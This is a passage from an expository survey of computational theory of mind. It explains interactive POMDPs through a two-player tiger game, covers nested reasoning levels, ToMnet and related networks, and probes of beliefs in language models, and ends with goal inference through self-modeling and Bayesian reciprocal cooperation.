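The first two rows add up to 0.85, which is what she would have believed if she had been playing alone. Her estimate of the probability that Jon thinks the tiger is on the left has risen from 0.5 to 0.745, because the growl she heard makes it more likely that he heard one from the same side.

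In general, Iris's new belief in tiger position *s*′ and model *m*′ is

*b*′(*s*′, *m*′) ∝ Σ *b*(*s*, *m*) × Pr(*a* | *m*) × Pr(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × Pr(*o* | *s*′, *a*) × Pr(*m*′ | *m*, *a*, *s*′)

The sum runs over the earlier positions *s*, the earlier models *m* and Jon's possible actions *a*. Iris's observation is *o*, and her own action is fixed. The last factor is the probability that Jon observes something that turns *m* into *m*′. If *m* is an intentional model, Jon's observation changes the belief inside it. If *m* is subintentional, Iris adds Jon's observation to its history.

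### Treating the other player as noise

Iris could instead treat Jon as part of the environment, a source of noise that opens each door with probability 0.1 on every turn. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi take these rates from the intentional model. If Iris knows nothing about Jon's belief, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so on a last turn his belief has a 0.1 chance of being above 0.9, where he opens one door, and a 0.1 chance of being below 0.1, where he opens the other.

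Jon's behaviour changes even though the noise rates stay fixed. In a three-turn game, after one growl from the left and no creak, the intentional model puts the probability that he opens a door on the second turn at only 0.034. Part of the difference arises because a player with turns remaining has more reason to listen, and the rest comes from tracking what Jon has probably heard. The table shows the effect on Iris after a second growl from the left, counting only growls.

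| How Iris treats Jon | Chance that he opens a door on turn two | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Value of opening the right door |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is absent | 0 | 0.970 | 6.7 |
| Intentional model | 0.034 | 0.967 | 6.4 |
| Noise | 0.2 | 0.953 | 4.8 |

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the two approaches using calculated values of this kind. The values are equal for a one-turn game, higher with the intentional model for two turns, and higher still for three. However, each value is calculated from the player's own model. In all three rows of the table, Iris opens the right door, and she would earn the same from doing so whichever model she used. Part of the reported advantage therefore arises only because the noise model overstates how often the tiger moves.

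A player earns more with the intentional model when it leads to a different choice. Suppose Iris starts a three-turn game 85% sure that the tiger is on the left. On the first turn she hears a growl from the right and a creak, and on the second turn another growl from the right and no creak. If she takes the creak as proof that Jon opened a door, she discards her old belief. She also knows that Jon has to start listening again and won't open another door for two turns. The two growls make her 97% sure that the tiger is on the right, so she opens the left door and expects to gain 6.7. If she treats Jon as noise and uses only the growls, she still gives her old belief some weight. She is then 89% sure that the tiger is on the right, just short of the threshold for opening a door, and spends her last turn listening.

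### When the other player may want something else

So far Iris has known Jon's frame, which includes his reward function. If she is unsure of it, she can run the same update over several possible reward functions. Suppose she gives even odds to a cautious Jon, who is like her, and a bold Jon, who loses only 10 for opening the tiger's door and hears the tiger correctly 95% of the time. Both listen on the first turn. On the second, the cautious Jon listens again, but the bold Jon opens a door, because a single growl makes him 95% sure and opening is then worth 9. Iris now has a 0.95 probability of hearing a creak if Jon is bold and 0.1 if he is cautious, so if she hears one, her probability that he is bold rises to 0.90.

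Her plan changes too. A bold Jon opens a door every second turn, so she hears at most two growls from each position of the tiger, one as he opens a door and one while he listens. She then has to open her own door on the same turn as he does, before the tiger moves again. With a cautious Jon, she often has time to hear a third growl.

A subintentional model such as "he opens a door every second turn" would support the same plan as long as conditions stay the same. But suppose the host hangs up a curtain that reduces the accuracy of the players' hearing to 70%. If Jon is cautious and used to open a door on the last turn after two matching growls, he now needs three, because two make him only 84% sure. Iris can calculate this from his rewards, but if she relied on his past behaviour, she would still expect him to need only two.

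*Learning Others' Intentional Models in Multi-Agent Settings Using Interactive POMDPs* (Han and Gmytrasiewicz, 2018) tests whether a player can learn the other's whole type. The unknowns were the other player's starting belief and seven numbers describing his rewards, his hearing and his model of how the tiger moves. The learner began with 2,000 random guesses, in which each reward could lie anywhere between −200 and 200. Against a player who opened a door only after three growls in a row from the same side, most of the guesses had gathered around the true values after 50 turns. It is surprising that they gathered around the true rewards, because doubling all of a rational player's rewards changes none of his choices. Behaviour alone cannot determine the scale of the rewards, so the starting range or the sampling method must have helped.

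Han and Gmytrasiewicz also tried a player like the bold Jon, and one who gains as much from listening as from finding the prize and therefore always listens. Simpler behaviour gives less evidence about its causes, since a player who always listens could have good or bad hearing and could fear the tiger a lot or hardly at all. Even so, they report better performance than methods that use subintentional models.

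### Levels of nesting

In these examples Jon has beliefs about the tiger but none about what Iris believes. If he had them, she would need beliefs about his beliefs about her, and so on. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop the regress by building models from the bottom up. A *level-0* player has beliefs only about the physical world and treats the other player as noise. A *level-1* player, like Iris so far, also has beliefs about which level-0 model fits the other player. A *level-2* player considers models up to level 1, so Iris would take into account that Jon, on hearing no creak, is working out what she has heard.

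The planner first solves the level-0 models as ordinary POMDPs. Their solutions give the action probabilities needed to solve the level-1 models, and the process repeats at each higher level. If the planner considers *M* models at each level, a level-*l* problem requires solving on the order of *M*^*l* POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is about 10 POMDPs at level 1 and 1,000 at level 3. Even a single POMDP is hard to solve, and no algorithm can solve every POMDP with an unlimited number of turns.

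Nested beliefs are also hard to write down. Jon's level-0 belief is one number. Iris's level-1 belief is a pair of curves over that number, one for each position of the tiger. A level-2 belief is a probability distribution over such curves. The curves can have any shape, so describing them may take any number of parameters. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2009) shows that a computable level-2 belief has to leave some level-1 beliefs without a probability unless the planner restricts their form.

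Their own method replaces the curves with a sample of specific cases, each consisting of a tiger position and a model of Jon. It moves every case forward one turn, weights it by how well it fits the observations, and draws a new sample according to the weights. In the tiger game, a level-1 update with 1,000 cases took a third of a second, compared with 85 seconds for a method that covers the possible beliefs with a grid. A level-2 update took nearly 12 minutes, compared with 77 minutes for the grid. Even with sampling, the level-2 update took about 2,000 times as long as the level-1 update.

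Planning further ahead also takes more computation. With three actions and six possible observations, one turn can lead to 18 different beliefs, and four turns to more than 100,000. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz's planner ran out of memory beyond four turns when it considered every observation. When it considered only a sample of the likely observations, it planned seven turns ahead in 12 minutes. Sampling helps less in games with few possible observations, because a sample soon includes nearly all of them.

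Other researchers save computation by assuming more about the other agent. In *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions*, Hoang and Low (2013) assume that the other agent can see the full state of the world. Their planner then doesn't need to track that agent's beliefs, and computation grows only in proportion to the depth of reasoning. In the tiger game, their planner would predict that Jon always knows where the prize is and opens that door every turn. Hoang and Low justify the assumption for settings where agents have accurate sensors, which they consider common in practice.

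*NestRL* (2026), a training method for AI systems that work with people, keeps the levels but drops the explicit beliefs. It trains each level's policy against a fixed set of partners from the level below, and a neural network learns to summarise the interaction so far. The summary helps the policy adapt to its partner but has no separate entry for what the partner wants. A method in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) avoids nesting by representing all the agents' beliefs as one point in a low-dimensional space. It covers beliefs about the world but not beliefs about other agents' beliefs.

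### Why a player cannot model an equal

A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0. If Iris and Jon are both at level 1, each underestimates the other's level. Suppose Jon heard the creak and the two growls from the right. Iris takes him for a level-0 player, who would be 89% sure and would listen, but he is 97% sure and opens the left door. Iris would model him correctly if she moved up to level 2, but not if he moved up too.

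Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi accept that their players can fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent, but reply that no real machine can remove the limit. With unlimited nesting, the exact beliefs and best actions are only *asymptotically computable*, meaning that a program can keep improving its approximation but never reaches the exact answer. They attribute this to self-reference, since a perfectly optimal Iris would have to model Jon's model of Iris. They also cite results on repeated games which suggest that players can come close to optimal, though they have not shown that these results apply to their framework.

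Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz add that choosing a nesting level is like choosing how much detail to include in any other model. The comparison is only partly convincing, because more nesting doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate, the way more detail usually does. If a level-0 player of rock-paper-scissors always plays rock, level 1 plays paper, level 2 plays scissors and level 3 plays rock again, and the cycle repeats at deeper levels. Researchers later studied whether a set of models can include the players who respond best to it (see "Two Bayesian players who must predict each other"), and what happens when the modelling has no limit (see "AIXI in a world that contains other AIXI agents").

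### Two successors from 2025

In November 2025, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*, proposed a version of the interactive POMDP that is easier to compute. Level-0 agents act at random or follow a simple rule, and agents at each higher level respond optimally to those below. The planner is uncertain how deeply the other agent reasons. It assumes that the level follows a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts, with average λ, and it revises λ as it watches the other agent play. If the prior has parameters *a* and *b*, and the other agent plays at levels *k*₁ to *k*ₘ in *m* rounds, the new estimate is

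λ = (*a* + *k*₁ + … + *k*ₘ) / (*b* + *m*)

With *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, the first estimate is 1.5. After three rounds at levels 2, 2 and 3, it rises to (3 + 7)/(2 + 3) = 2.

In one variant, an agent assumes that everyone else is exactly one level below it. In the other, it assumes a mixture of all the lower levels. When λ is 1.5, for example, a level-2 agent expects level 0 with probability 0.4 and level 1 with probability 0.6. The mixture is more realistic but harder to respond to. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (2025) shows that the best response to an opponent who may be using any of several simple strategies can require unlimited memory. Zhu and colleagues therefore use an approximation in which the agent calculates how good each action would be against each level if it knew the level for certain, then averages the results. The agent never takes an action just to find out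 the other player's level.

Zhu and colleagues say that an agent may not know the others' reward functions, but their planner needs those functions to work out what a level-1 or level-2 opponent would do. The update changes only the planner's estimate of how deeply the opponent reasons. If a driver ignored a shortcut because she liked the view, the planner would have to attribute this to shallow reasoning. The framework also assumes that every agent sees the full state of the world, so it would not fit the tiger game without changes. The paper reports no experiments.

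*Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues, August 2025) describes a planner that allows for hidden facts and mistaken beliefs. In *active inference*, an agent chooses actions both to bring about the observations it prefers and to gain information. This planner stores its own beliefs and preferences separately from those it attributes to the other agent, so it can distinguish what the other agent will see from what that agent expects to see. It first considers what the other agent might do, then its own options in each case, then what each of them would observe.

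Pitliya and colleagues tested the new planner on a 3-by-3 grid. In one task, two agents in opposite corners had to swap places. When neither modelled the other, both headed through the centre, collided and stayed stuck permanently. When one of them used the planner, it predicted the other's route and went around. In another task, both agents knew of one apple, and more apples could appear elsewhere. Without the planner, both went for the known apple and one got nothing to eat. With it, one agent left the known apple to the other and found another.

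In both tasks the planner already knew the other agent's goal. A planner that assumed the wrong goal could have taken an unnecessary detour if the other agent had been heading for a square next to the centre instead of the far corner. The evidence also consists of single illustrative runs, without statistics over repeated trials.

Only one agent in each pair had the planner, which modelled the other agent's beliefs about the world but not its beliefs about the planning agent. If both agents had used the planner in the apple task, each might have expected the other to take the known apple, and neither would have gone for it. Pitliya and colleagues leave for future work pairs of such planners and goals that a planner has to learn.

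## A neural network that learns to predict unfamiliar agents

Bayesian inverse planning (see "Food trucks: inferring wants and beliefs from one walk") and the interactive POMDP both need a hand-written planner. It specifies how agents turn beliefs and wants into actions, so that an observer can reason backwards from the actions. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced ToMnet, a neural network that learns this relationship instead. It watches many agents and learns to predict new ones.

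### How ToMnet works

ToMnet trains on a long series of different agents, which may differ in their rewards, senses or policies. For each agent, it receives recordings of a few past episodes, and often the start of a new one, and predicts what the agent will do next. Because it receives only a little data about each agent, it can improve only by getting better at learning about unfamiliar agents from that little data. This is called *meta-learning*, or learning to learn.

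The network has three parts. The *character network* turns each past episode into a short list of numbers and adds the lists together to summarise what the agent is generally like. The *mental-state network* combines that summary with the current episode so far to produce a second summary, of what the agent may be thinking now. The *prediction network* uses both summaries and the current state to output the probability of each next action, the probability that the agent will eventually eat each object, and a map of where it is likely to spend its time. Training adjusts all three parts together to reduce the errors in these predictions.

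Rabinowitz and colleagues compare ToMnet's trained weights to a prior, because the weights encode general predictions about agents. They compare its summaries of individual agents to a posterior. ToMnet receives the whole environment and every action as input, but never an agent's reward function, policy or identity, or how far the agent can see.

### Random agents

All the agents acted on 11-by-11 grids, where they could move in four directions or stay put. The first agents had no goals, and each chose among the five actions with fixed probabilities, regardless of its surroundings. Most agents in one population took the same action nearly every time, while most in another varied their actions.

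This case has an exact Bayesian answer to compare with ToMnet's. If an agent has taken an action *k* times in *n* observations, the probability that it takes that action next is

(α + *k*) / (5α + *n*)

where α is 0.01 for the repetitive population and 3 for the mixed one. After a single step up, the probability of another is 0.96 for a repetitive agent and 0.25 for a mixed one. ToMnet came close to the exact answers after training on 1,000 agents from a population.

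ToMnet also learned to handle both populations at once. If the two are equally common, the exact probability of another step up is 0.61 after one such step and 0.84 after two, because two identical moves suggest a repetitive agent. But a network trained only on repetitive agents will be far too confident about a mixed agent, and ToMnet's predictions got worse on populations it had not trained on. A learned observer depends on its prior as much as a Bayesian observer does, and it learns that prior from the agents it observes in training.

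### Agents with goals

The next agents could see the whole grid and planned the best route to one of four objects. Each agent had its own rewards, usually with a strong preference for one object, and lost 0.01 for every step. Given one past episode, ToMnet predicted which object the agent would choose on a new grid. With no past episodes, it still predicted sensible behaviour, such as eating the only object within reach.

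When Rabinowitz and colleagues limited the character summary to two numbers and plotted them, agents with the same favourite object fell into the same cluster. This happened even when ToMnet was trained only to predict the next action, so it had learned to represent the agents' preferences without any explicit information about them.

Rabinowitz and colleagues then raised the penalty for each step to 0.5 for a fifth of the agents. No object was worth more than 1, so even a favourite was not worth two extra steps, and these agents generally took whatever was nearest. If ToMnet was shown an agent making a long detour to the orange object, it predicted that the agent would fetch the orange object from anywhere on a new grid. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would do so again.

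A short calculation shows why this is reasonable. Suppose high-cost agents always take the nearest of the four objects, while ordinary agents take their favourite, which is nearest a quarter of the time. Seeing an agent take the nearest object then raises the probability that it is a high-cost agent from 0.2 to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.5, and seeing it take a farther object lowers that probability to 0.

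### Agents trained by reinforcement learning

The third group were neural networks themselves. Each had learned to visit a marked square and then eat its favourite object. Some were blind and could remember only their own past actions and rewards. Others saw a 5-by-5 window around them but had no memory, and the rest had both. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 120 of these agents and tested it on 120 others.

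The table shows how each part of ToMnet contributed. The scores are losses, so lower is better. For the next action, guessing uniformly among the five options gives a loss of 1.61, and a loss of 0.73 corresponds to giving the true action a probability of about 0.48.

| Version of ToMnet | Next action | Object eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction network only | 1.12 | 0.36 |
| With the character network | 0.86 | 0.16 |
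| With the mental-state network | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| All three | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| All three, character summaries shuffled between agents | 1.69 | 0.78 |
| All three, mental-state summaries shuffled between agents | 1.20 | 0.23 |

Shuffling the character summaries ruined ToMnet's predictions of which object an agent would eat, while shuffling the mental-state summaries did much less damage. The character summary therefore held most of ToMnet's information about an agent's goal.

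When Rabinowitz and colleagues penalised ToMnet for putting too much information into its summary of an agent, the network used only four of the summary's eight numbers. Two encoded which of the three kinds of agent it was watching, and the other two encoded the agent's favourite object. The summaries also split the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers had not known about, one that explored by following the wall on its right and one that followed the wall on its left.

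The clean split between goals and abilities probably comes partly from how the researchers made the agents. They trained each network to prefer one object, then produced versions with the other three preferences by relabelling the objects it saw, so every kind of agent came with every preference. If the blind agents had all preferred the same object, training would not have pushed ToMnet to store blindness and that preference separately.

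### The moved-object test

Psychologists often test for theory of mind with the *Sally-Anne test*. A child watches someone put an object in one place and leave. The object then moves to a new place, and the child has to say where the person thinks it is. The correct answer is the old place, so a child who answers from her own knowledge gets it wrong. Infants and apes cannot answer in words, so researchers record where they look in anticipation. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested ToMnet similarly, using its predictions of what an agent would do.

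The agents had a memory and could see only a 5-by-5 window around them. An agent passed its favourite object on the way to the marked square. When it stepped on the square, the four objects sometimes swapped places. If the swap happened within two squares of the agent, it saw the change and became much less likely to turn back towards the favourite object's old position. Swaps further away did not change its behaviour.

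ToMnet received every swap as input, but it predicted that the agents would react to nearby swaps and largely ignore distant ones. The predicted effect declined more gradually with distance than the real one, and ToMnet somewhat overestimated the effect of distant swaps. It also predicted that agents would correct themselves once they came across the change. When the agents had different visual ranges, ToMnet inferred from past behaviour how far each agent could see and adjusted its predictions.

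The results were much the same when ToMnet had never seen a swap in training, which Rabinowitz and colleagues found their most surprising result. They concluded that an observer can learn to expect false beliefs simply by watching competent agents that see only part of their world, and they did not attribute this to any special feature of the network.

To pass the test, ToMnet had to distinguish the information available to the agent from its own information, but not the agent's beliefs from its desires. A network could also pass by using a single rule: an agent turns back to where it last passed the object it usually eats, unless something changes within two squares of the agent. This rule maps histories to actions without using beliefs or utilities. Rabinowitz and colleagues named the character and mental-state networks after what they hoped each would learn, but nothing in the training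 keeps desires in the character network and beliefs in the mental-state network.

The test also changed only what an agent could know, not its goal. Changing just the two numbers that encode an agent's favourite object might let ToMnet predict what the same agent would do with a different goal. Rabinowitz and colleagues tried something similar with exploration, giving ToMnet the average summary of each wall-following group to predict how the group's members would move, but they report no such experiment on goals.

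Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained a version of ToMnet that reports beliefs directly. The agents learned to output where they thought each object was, and ToMnet learned to predict these reports from behaviour. It correctly predicted that agents with a narrower view would hold more false beliefs. However, it needed the agents' own reports as training labels, and the researchers doubt that the method will scale, because people rarely have such direct access to what others believe. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* also relies on labels, training a descendant of ToMnet on the true intentions of partners in a simulated kitchen, such as picking up an onion. ToMnet itself only observes other agents (for networks that learn about others by playing against them, see "Learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with and without the other's payoffs").

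### A network with separate beliefs and desires

The network that Doering and colleagues built predicts a simulated pedestrian's destination only from his current walk and its estimates of his preferences and beliefs, so it has to separate the two. One part reads ten of his past walks and estimates how much he likes each of the 24 destinations. Another part also reads his five most recent walks and estimates which destinations he believes are open. For example, if he used to eat at a café every week but has stopped going, he may think it has closed.

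The table gives the percentage of walks for which each model's first guess was right, for pedestrians it had trained on and for new ones.

| Model | Halfway, known | Halfway, new | 90% of the way, known | 90% of the way, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most-visited destination | 12.3 | 15.4 | 12.3 | 15.4 |
| Network, current walk only | 28.0 | 26.5 | 51.5 | 50.6 |
| Network, past walks added | 31.5 | 28.8 | 47.2 | 45.2 |
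| Same, also trained to report beliefs and desires | 31.5 | 27.5 | 48.8 | 46.0 |
| Network with separate beliefs and desires | 36.3 | 36.1 | 58.5 | 60.4 |
| Bayesian inverse planning | 34.8 | 40.4 | 67.7 | 71.3 |

The Bayesian planner has an advantage it would not have with real people, because its assumption about how pedestrians choose their routes closely matches the simulator's. Among the networks, the one with separate beliefs and desires did best, but it lost its lead in another set of five training runs for each network, averaging 19.6% while the unconstrained network with the same training labels averaged 25.3%. The two were about level when the researchers included many more false beliefs in the simulation. Overall, separating beliefs from desires does not reliably make predictions better or worse.

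Its main benefit is that a user can edit an estimate and see how the prediction changes. Editing desires worked well. Giving a pedestrian a preference for a single category of destination raised that category's probability by 34 percentage points halfway through a walk. A milder edit, which gave him the average estimated preferences of pedestrians heading for that category, raised it by 15 points.

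Editing beliefs changed the predictions much less. Doering and colleagues took walks that ended at one of a pedestrian's three favourite places and edited the beliefs given to the network so that he believed the place was closed. The predicted probability that he would go there fell by only 1.5 percentage points on average for known pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. It should have fallen to zero, because the simulated pedestrians never set out for a place they believe is closed. One likely reason is that false beliefs were rare in training. Each pedestrian mistook at most five of the 24 places for closed, so the network could predict well while making little use of beliefs.

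A harder test compared the edited predictions with what a simulated pedestrian would do. The simulator gave the pedestrian the edited belief or desire and chose a new destination for him. The network's first guess matched this destination in 6% to 22% of cases, depending on the type of edit and how common false beliefs were, and its top five guesses included it in 33% to 47%. Random guessing would be right about 4% of the time with one guess and 21% with five. Some mismatch is unavoidable because the simulator chooses destinations partly at random.

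Doering and colleagues trained the network on the simulator's true mental states, and they say explicitly that they do not claim anyone could recover these states from behaviour alone. The network learned which explanation was right from these labels, so the results do not solve the problem of the man who crosses the bridge, whose behaviour fits a love of coffee and a love of bridges equally well.

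Doering and colleagues suggest substitutes for the labels that are missing for real people. The places someone visits are evidence of what they want. If they change their route only after a public announcement that a station has closed, that is evidence of what they believed before and after the announcement. Both kinds of evidence are noisy, and the evidence about beliefs is available only when researchers know when the announcement was made.

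### Beliefs and goals inside language models

Researchers have also looked for representations of other people's mental states in large language models, which learn from text, usually without such labels. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave a small model, Mistral-7B, stories such as one in which a barista fills a jug with oat milk and a colleague swaps it for almond milk, with or without her noticing. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity, and some identified what the barista believed more than 80% of the time. Shifting the activity towards "she believes this, but it is false" raised the model's score on false-belief questions from 33% to 66%. The mechanism may not be specific to minds, because Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, found the same pattern of activity in a newer model for photographs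 that no longer match the scene. The evidence that language models represent others' goals is weaker. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had three openly available models play repeated games against one of two types of opponent. When the types differed in how often they chose each action, probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time. When the types differed in their payoffs, accuracy was at best around 65% and sometimes close to chance, though this version is also harder because the model has to work out how each type would play. The larger models still chose the best response most often in this version. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that these models may have reacted directly to the opponent's past moves, without representing its type.

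### Asking what an agent would do with a different goal

ToMnet can learn to predict any agent that behaves regularly enough, even if nobody has thought of a planner that fits it, which is how it identified the wall-followers. Doering and colleagues' network would have to describe a wall-follower using 24 preferences and 24 beliefs, none of which is about walls. Its advantage is that a user can ask what a pedestrian would do if he stopped liking coffee, as long as the new goal is one of the destinations on the network's list.

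A model that accepts a new goal or belief as input can still make a wrong prediction. When a Bayesian planner is given someone's belief that the café is closed, it computes a new plan that leaves out the café. A neural network has only learned how destinations varied with beliefs in its training data, so if beliefs rarely affected destinations there, it will keep predicting that people will go to a café they believe is closed.

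## Using one's own policy to guess another agent's goal

ToMnet has to watch many agents before it can predict a new one. An agent that has learned to pursue several goals can instead use its own policy as a model of how someone with each of those goals might behave. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) used this idea in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced a method called *Self Other-Modeling*. The agent looks at the game from the other player's position and searches for the goal that would have made it act as that player did.

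### One network, two uses

Each agent has a neural network *f* with weights θ. The network takes the state of the game, one player's goal, and the other player's goal, and outputs a probability for each of the first player's actions and an estimate of future reward. To choose its own action, the agent enters its own goal first and its estimate of the other player's goal second. To interpret the other player's action, it swaps the two goals and treats the other player's location as its own.

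After the other player takes an action *a*, the agent looks for the goal estimate *z* that minimises

loss(*z*) = −log *f*(*a* | state seen from the other player's side, *z*, own goal; θ)

The loss is low when the network gives a high probability to what the other player did. The search reduces the loss by changing only the input *z* while θ stays fixed, whereas ordinary training would change θ.

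Suppose the other player's goal is to collect orange, cyan or red coins, and the estimate starts with a weight of 1/3 on each colour. The other player steps left. The network would give that step a probability of 0.7 if the goal were cyan and 0.1 if it were either other colour. If its output for a blend of goals is the average of these, it gives the step a probability of 0.3, so the loss is −log 0.3 = 1.20. The agent calculates how the loss changes with each part of *z*, then moves *z* slightly in the direction that lowers it. With the step size of 0.1 that Raileanu and colleagues used, one update raises the weight on cyan from 0.333 to 0.348, and ten updates raise it to about 0.48. (The real method also adds random noise to the blend.) The agent then chooses its own move as if the goal were certainly cyan, but keeps the blended estimate for the next turn.

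Bayes' rule would give cyan a probability of 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.78 after the same step. With three colours, the agent could calculate this exactly by running the network three times. Searching by small updates is more useful when there are too many goals to try one by one. An agent that acts on the single most likely goal also discards its uncertainty, whereas the players in the tiger game used theirs when planning.

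When the game ends, the agent updates θ from its own rewards using ordinary reinforcement learning. It never trains a separate model of the other player.

### Results in three games

Raileanu and colleagues compared these agents with three simpler kinds. The first had no model of the other player. The second and third learned to predict the other player's next action, the second with an extra output on its own network and the third with a separate network. They also tested an agent that knew the other player's true goal, to show how well an agent could do with perfect inference.

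In the coin game, two partners have ten moves each on a grid with four coins in each of three colours. Each partner has a target colour that the other cannot see. Both receive the same reward, calculated from their combined coins: the square of the number in one partner's colour, plus the square of the number in the other's, minus the square of the number in the third colour. If the targets are orange and cyan, collecting four orange coins, three cyan and one red earns 16 + 9 − 1 = 24. A player who knows only its own target colour cannot tell which of the other two is worth collecting.

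Agents using Self Other-Modeling earned more than all three simpler kinds of agent, and picked up considerably more coins in their partner's colour than in the useless one. The agents that predicted actions guessed their partner's next move correctly about half the time, but picked up these two colours equally often. Their predictions must have contained some information about the partner's goal, since partners move towards the coins they want. Having the goal as a separate input made that information easier to use, although training the action predictors differently might also have worked.

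In the competitive recipe game, each player needs three items, and there are only enough items for one player to finish. Self Other-Modeling won about 75–80% of games against each of the simpler agents, which won 15–20%, but it lost by a wide margin to the agent that knew its opponent's goal.

In the door game, both players earn 3 points when either reaches its goal. The goal is behind a door that stays open only while the partner stands on the matching switch, so the partner has to work out which door to open. Self Other-Modeling did best among the agents that had to infer the goal, but its lead was smaller. Every agent had to learn both roles first, because an agent can interpret a partner heading for a door only after it has learned to head for doors itself.

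Across the three games, the agents settled on the right goal in about 60–80% of episodes. In the coin and recipe games, 80% of these correct inferences came within the first five steps. Because of the search, these agents trained more slowly than the simpler ones.

### When the other agent is different

The method assumes that the other player would act as the agent itself would with the same goal. It represents the other player's utility function only as a goal label, whose meaning comes from the agent's own network. The assumption was reasonable in the experiments because all the players had learned the same games from the same kinds of reward. Raileanu and colleagues leave players who differ in more than their goals to future work.

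Suppose Mira has learned to fetch a lantern, a rope or a bucket and carry it back to her tent. Tom wants to see the stars, so he looks for lanterns and throws them in the lake. His steps towards a lantern are equally likely whether he wants to use it or get rid of it. Mira interprets them using her own policy, so she infers the goal "lantern" and expects him to bring it back. If she wants to help, she will hand him a second lantern, even though he wants fewer of them around.

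Seeing him throw the lantern away may not correct her guess. If her network gives that action a probability of 0.01 under "lantern" and 0.001 under "rope" or "bucket", then "lantern" is still the best explanation on her list. A low probability under every goal could be a sign that her list is incomplete, but Self Other-Modeling doesn't check for this. Adding the label "destroy the lantern" wouldn't help until she had practised destroying lanterns, because her network would have no policy for that goal. A planner could compute that policy without practice, from a utility function that gives a negative value to working lanterns.

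Beliefs cause a similar problem. Both players could see the whole board in these three games, so neither could be mistaken about where anything was. If Mira saw someone move the lantern while Tom was away, and used the new location to predict what he would do, she would fail the Sally-Anne test.

Some methods use the agent's own rewards, rather than its policy, to model others. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), an agent uses its past experience to estimate how good it would be to be in another agent's place. *EMOTE* (2023) uses the learner's own value function to help infer another agent's reward function, implicitly assuming that the two agents are similar even if their goals differ.

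*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) uses projection to make agents value each other's rewards without observing them. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions, then applies the same predictor to the others' experiences. If the agents' reward functions differ, the predictor estimates the reward the observer would have received in the other's place rather than the other's actual reward. For example, an agent rewarded for eating peanuts would predict that an allergic agent also benefits from eating them.

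The tests used three games in which agents must give up some of their own reward to cooperate, such as by cleaning a river so that apples can grow for everyone. In all three, the best agents using projected rewards earned more total reward as a group than agents that maximized only their own. In two of the games, they matched agents that could see the others' true rewards. However, every agent in the main experiments received the same reward for the same event, so projecting an agent's own rewards onto others was correct by design.

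### Cooperating with those who have the same utility function

An agent can also treat similarity as something to infer from evidence. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent called the *Bayesian Reciprocator*, which cares about other players to the extent that it believes they share its way of caring about others. Its utility function is

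*U*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ + Σ *R*ⱼ × *B*ᵢⱼ

*R*ᵢ is player *i*'s own payoff, *R*ⱼ is player *j*'s payoff, and *B*ᵢⱼ is the probability *i* assigns to *j* having the same utility function as *i*. The sum runs over all other players. A Reciprocator values another player's payoff as much as its own if it is certain that player is also a Reciprocator, and gives that payoff no weight if it is certain the player is not. The model also includes Selfish players, who value only their own payoffs, and Altruistic players, who value everyone's equally.

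Suppose Alice and Bob take turns to either keep what they have or give up 1 to give the other player 3. Giving is worth 3*B* − 1 to a Reciprocator, so it gives if *B* is above 1/3. Bob is a Reciprocator. He starts with a probability of 0.5 that Alice is one too, and 0.25 for each of the other types. If players do the opposite of what they intend 5% of the time, Bayes' rule gives the following beliefs.

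| What has happened | Alice is a Reciprocator | Selfish | Altruistic | Bob's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | give |
| Alice kept | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.05 | keep |
| Alice gave | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.33 | give |
| Bob kept, then Alice kept | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.02 | give |
| Bob kept, then Alice gave | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.86 | keep |

If Alice moves first and refuses to give, Bob has strong evidence that she isn't a Reciprocator. Her refusal isn't strong evidence if Bob has just refused her, because a Reciprocator would also have taken him for a selfish player and refused. If she gives anyway, Bob concludes that she is altruistic and stops giving to her, because his utility function gives weight only to other Reciprocators.

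To interpret Alice's refusal, Bob has to know what she believed about him. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid the nested models of the interactive POMDP by assuming that players know which events they have both seen. Bob then assumes Alice's beliefs about him match those of an outside observer who saw only these shared events. This requires one set of beliefs for each group of players with shared observations. The number of groups can grow exponentially with the number of players when events are partly private.

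The researchers tested the Reciprocator in simulated populations of ten players. Players faced a new choice each time, with randomly drawn costs and benefits, so no rule written for one particular game would work. In each generation, one player usually copied another's type, favouring players with high payoffs, but occasionally switched to a random type. Selfish players were the most common when pairs met only once or twice, and Reciprocators were the most common when pairs met three times or more. With nine meetings, Reciprocators stayed ahead of selfish players as long as fewer than 30% of actions went wrong.

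Reciprocators also succeeded when no pair met twice, provided that enough players could watch others' interactions. They were more sensitive to observation errors, and selfish players won once 7.5% of observations were wrong. Such errors violate the assumption behind the shortcut, because two players can believe they saw the same event when they did not.

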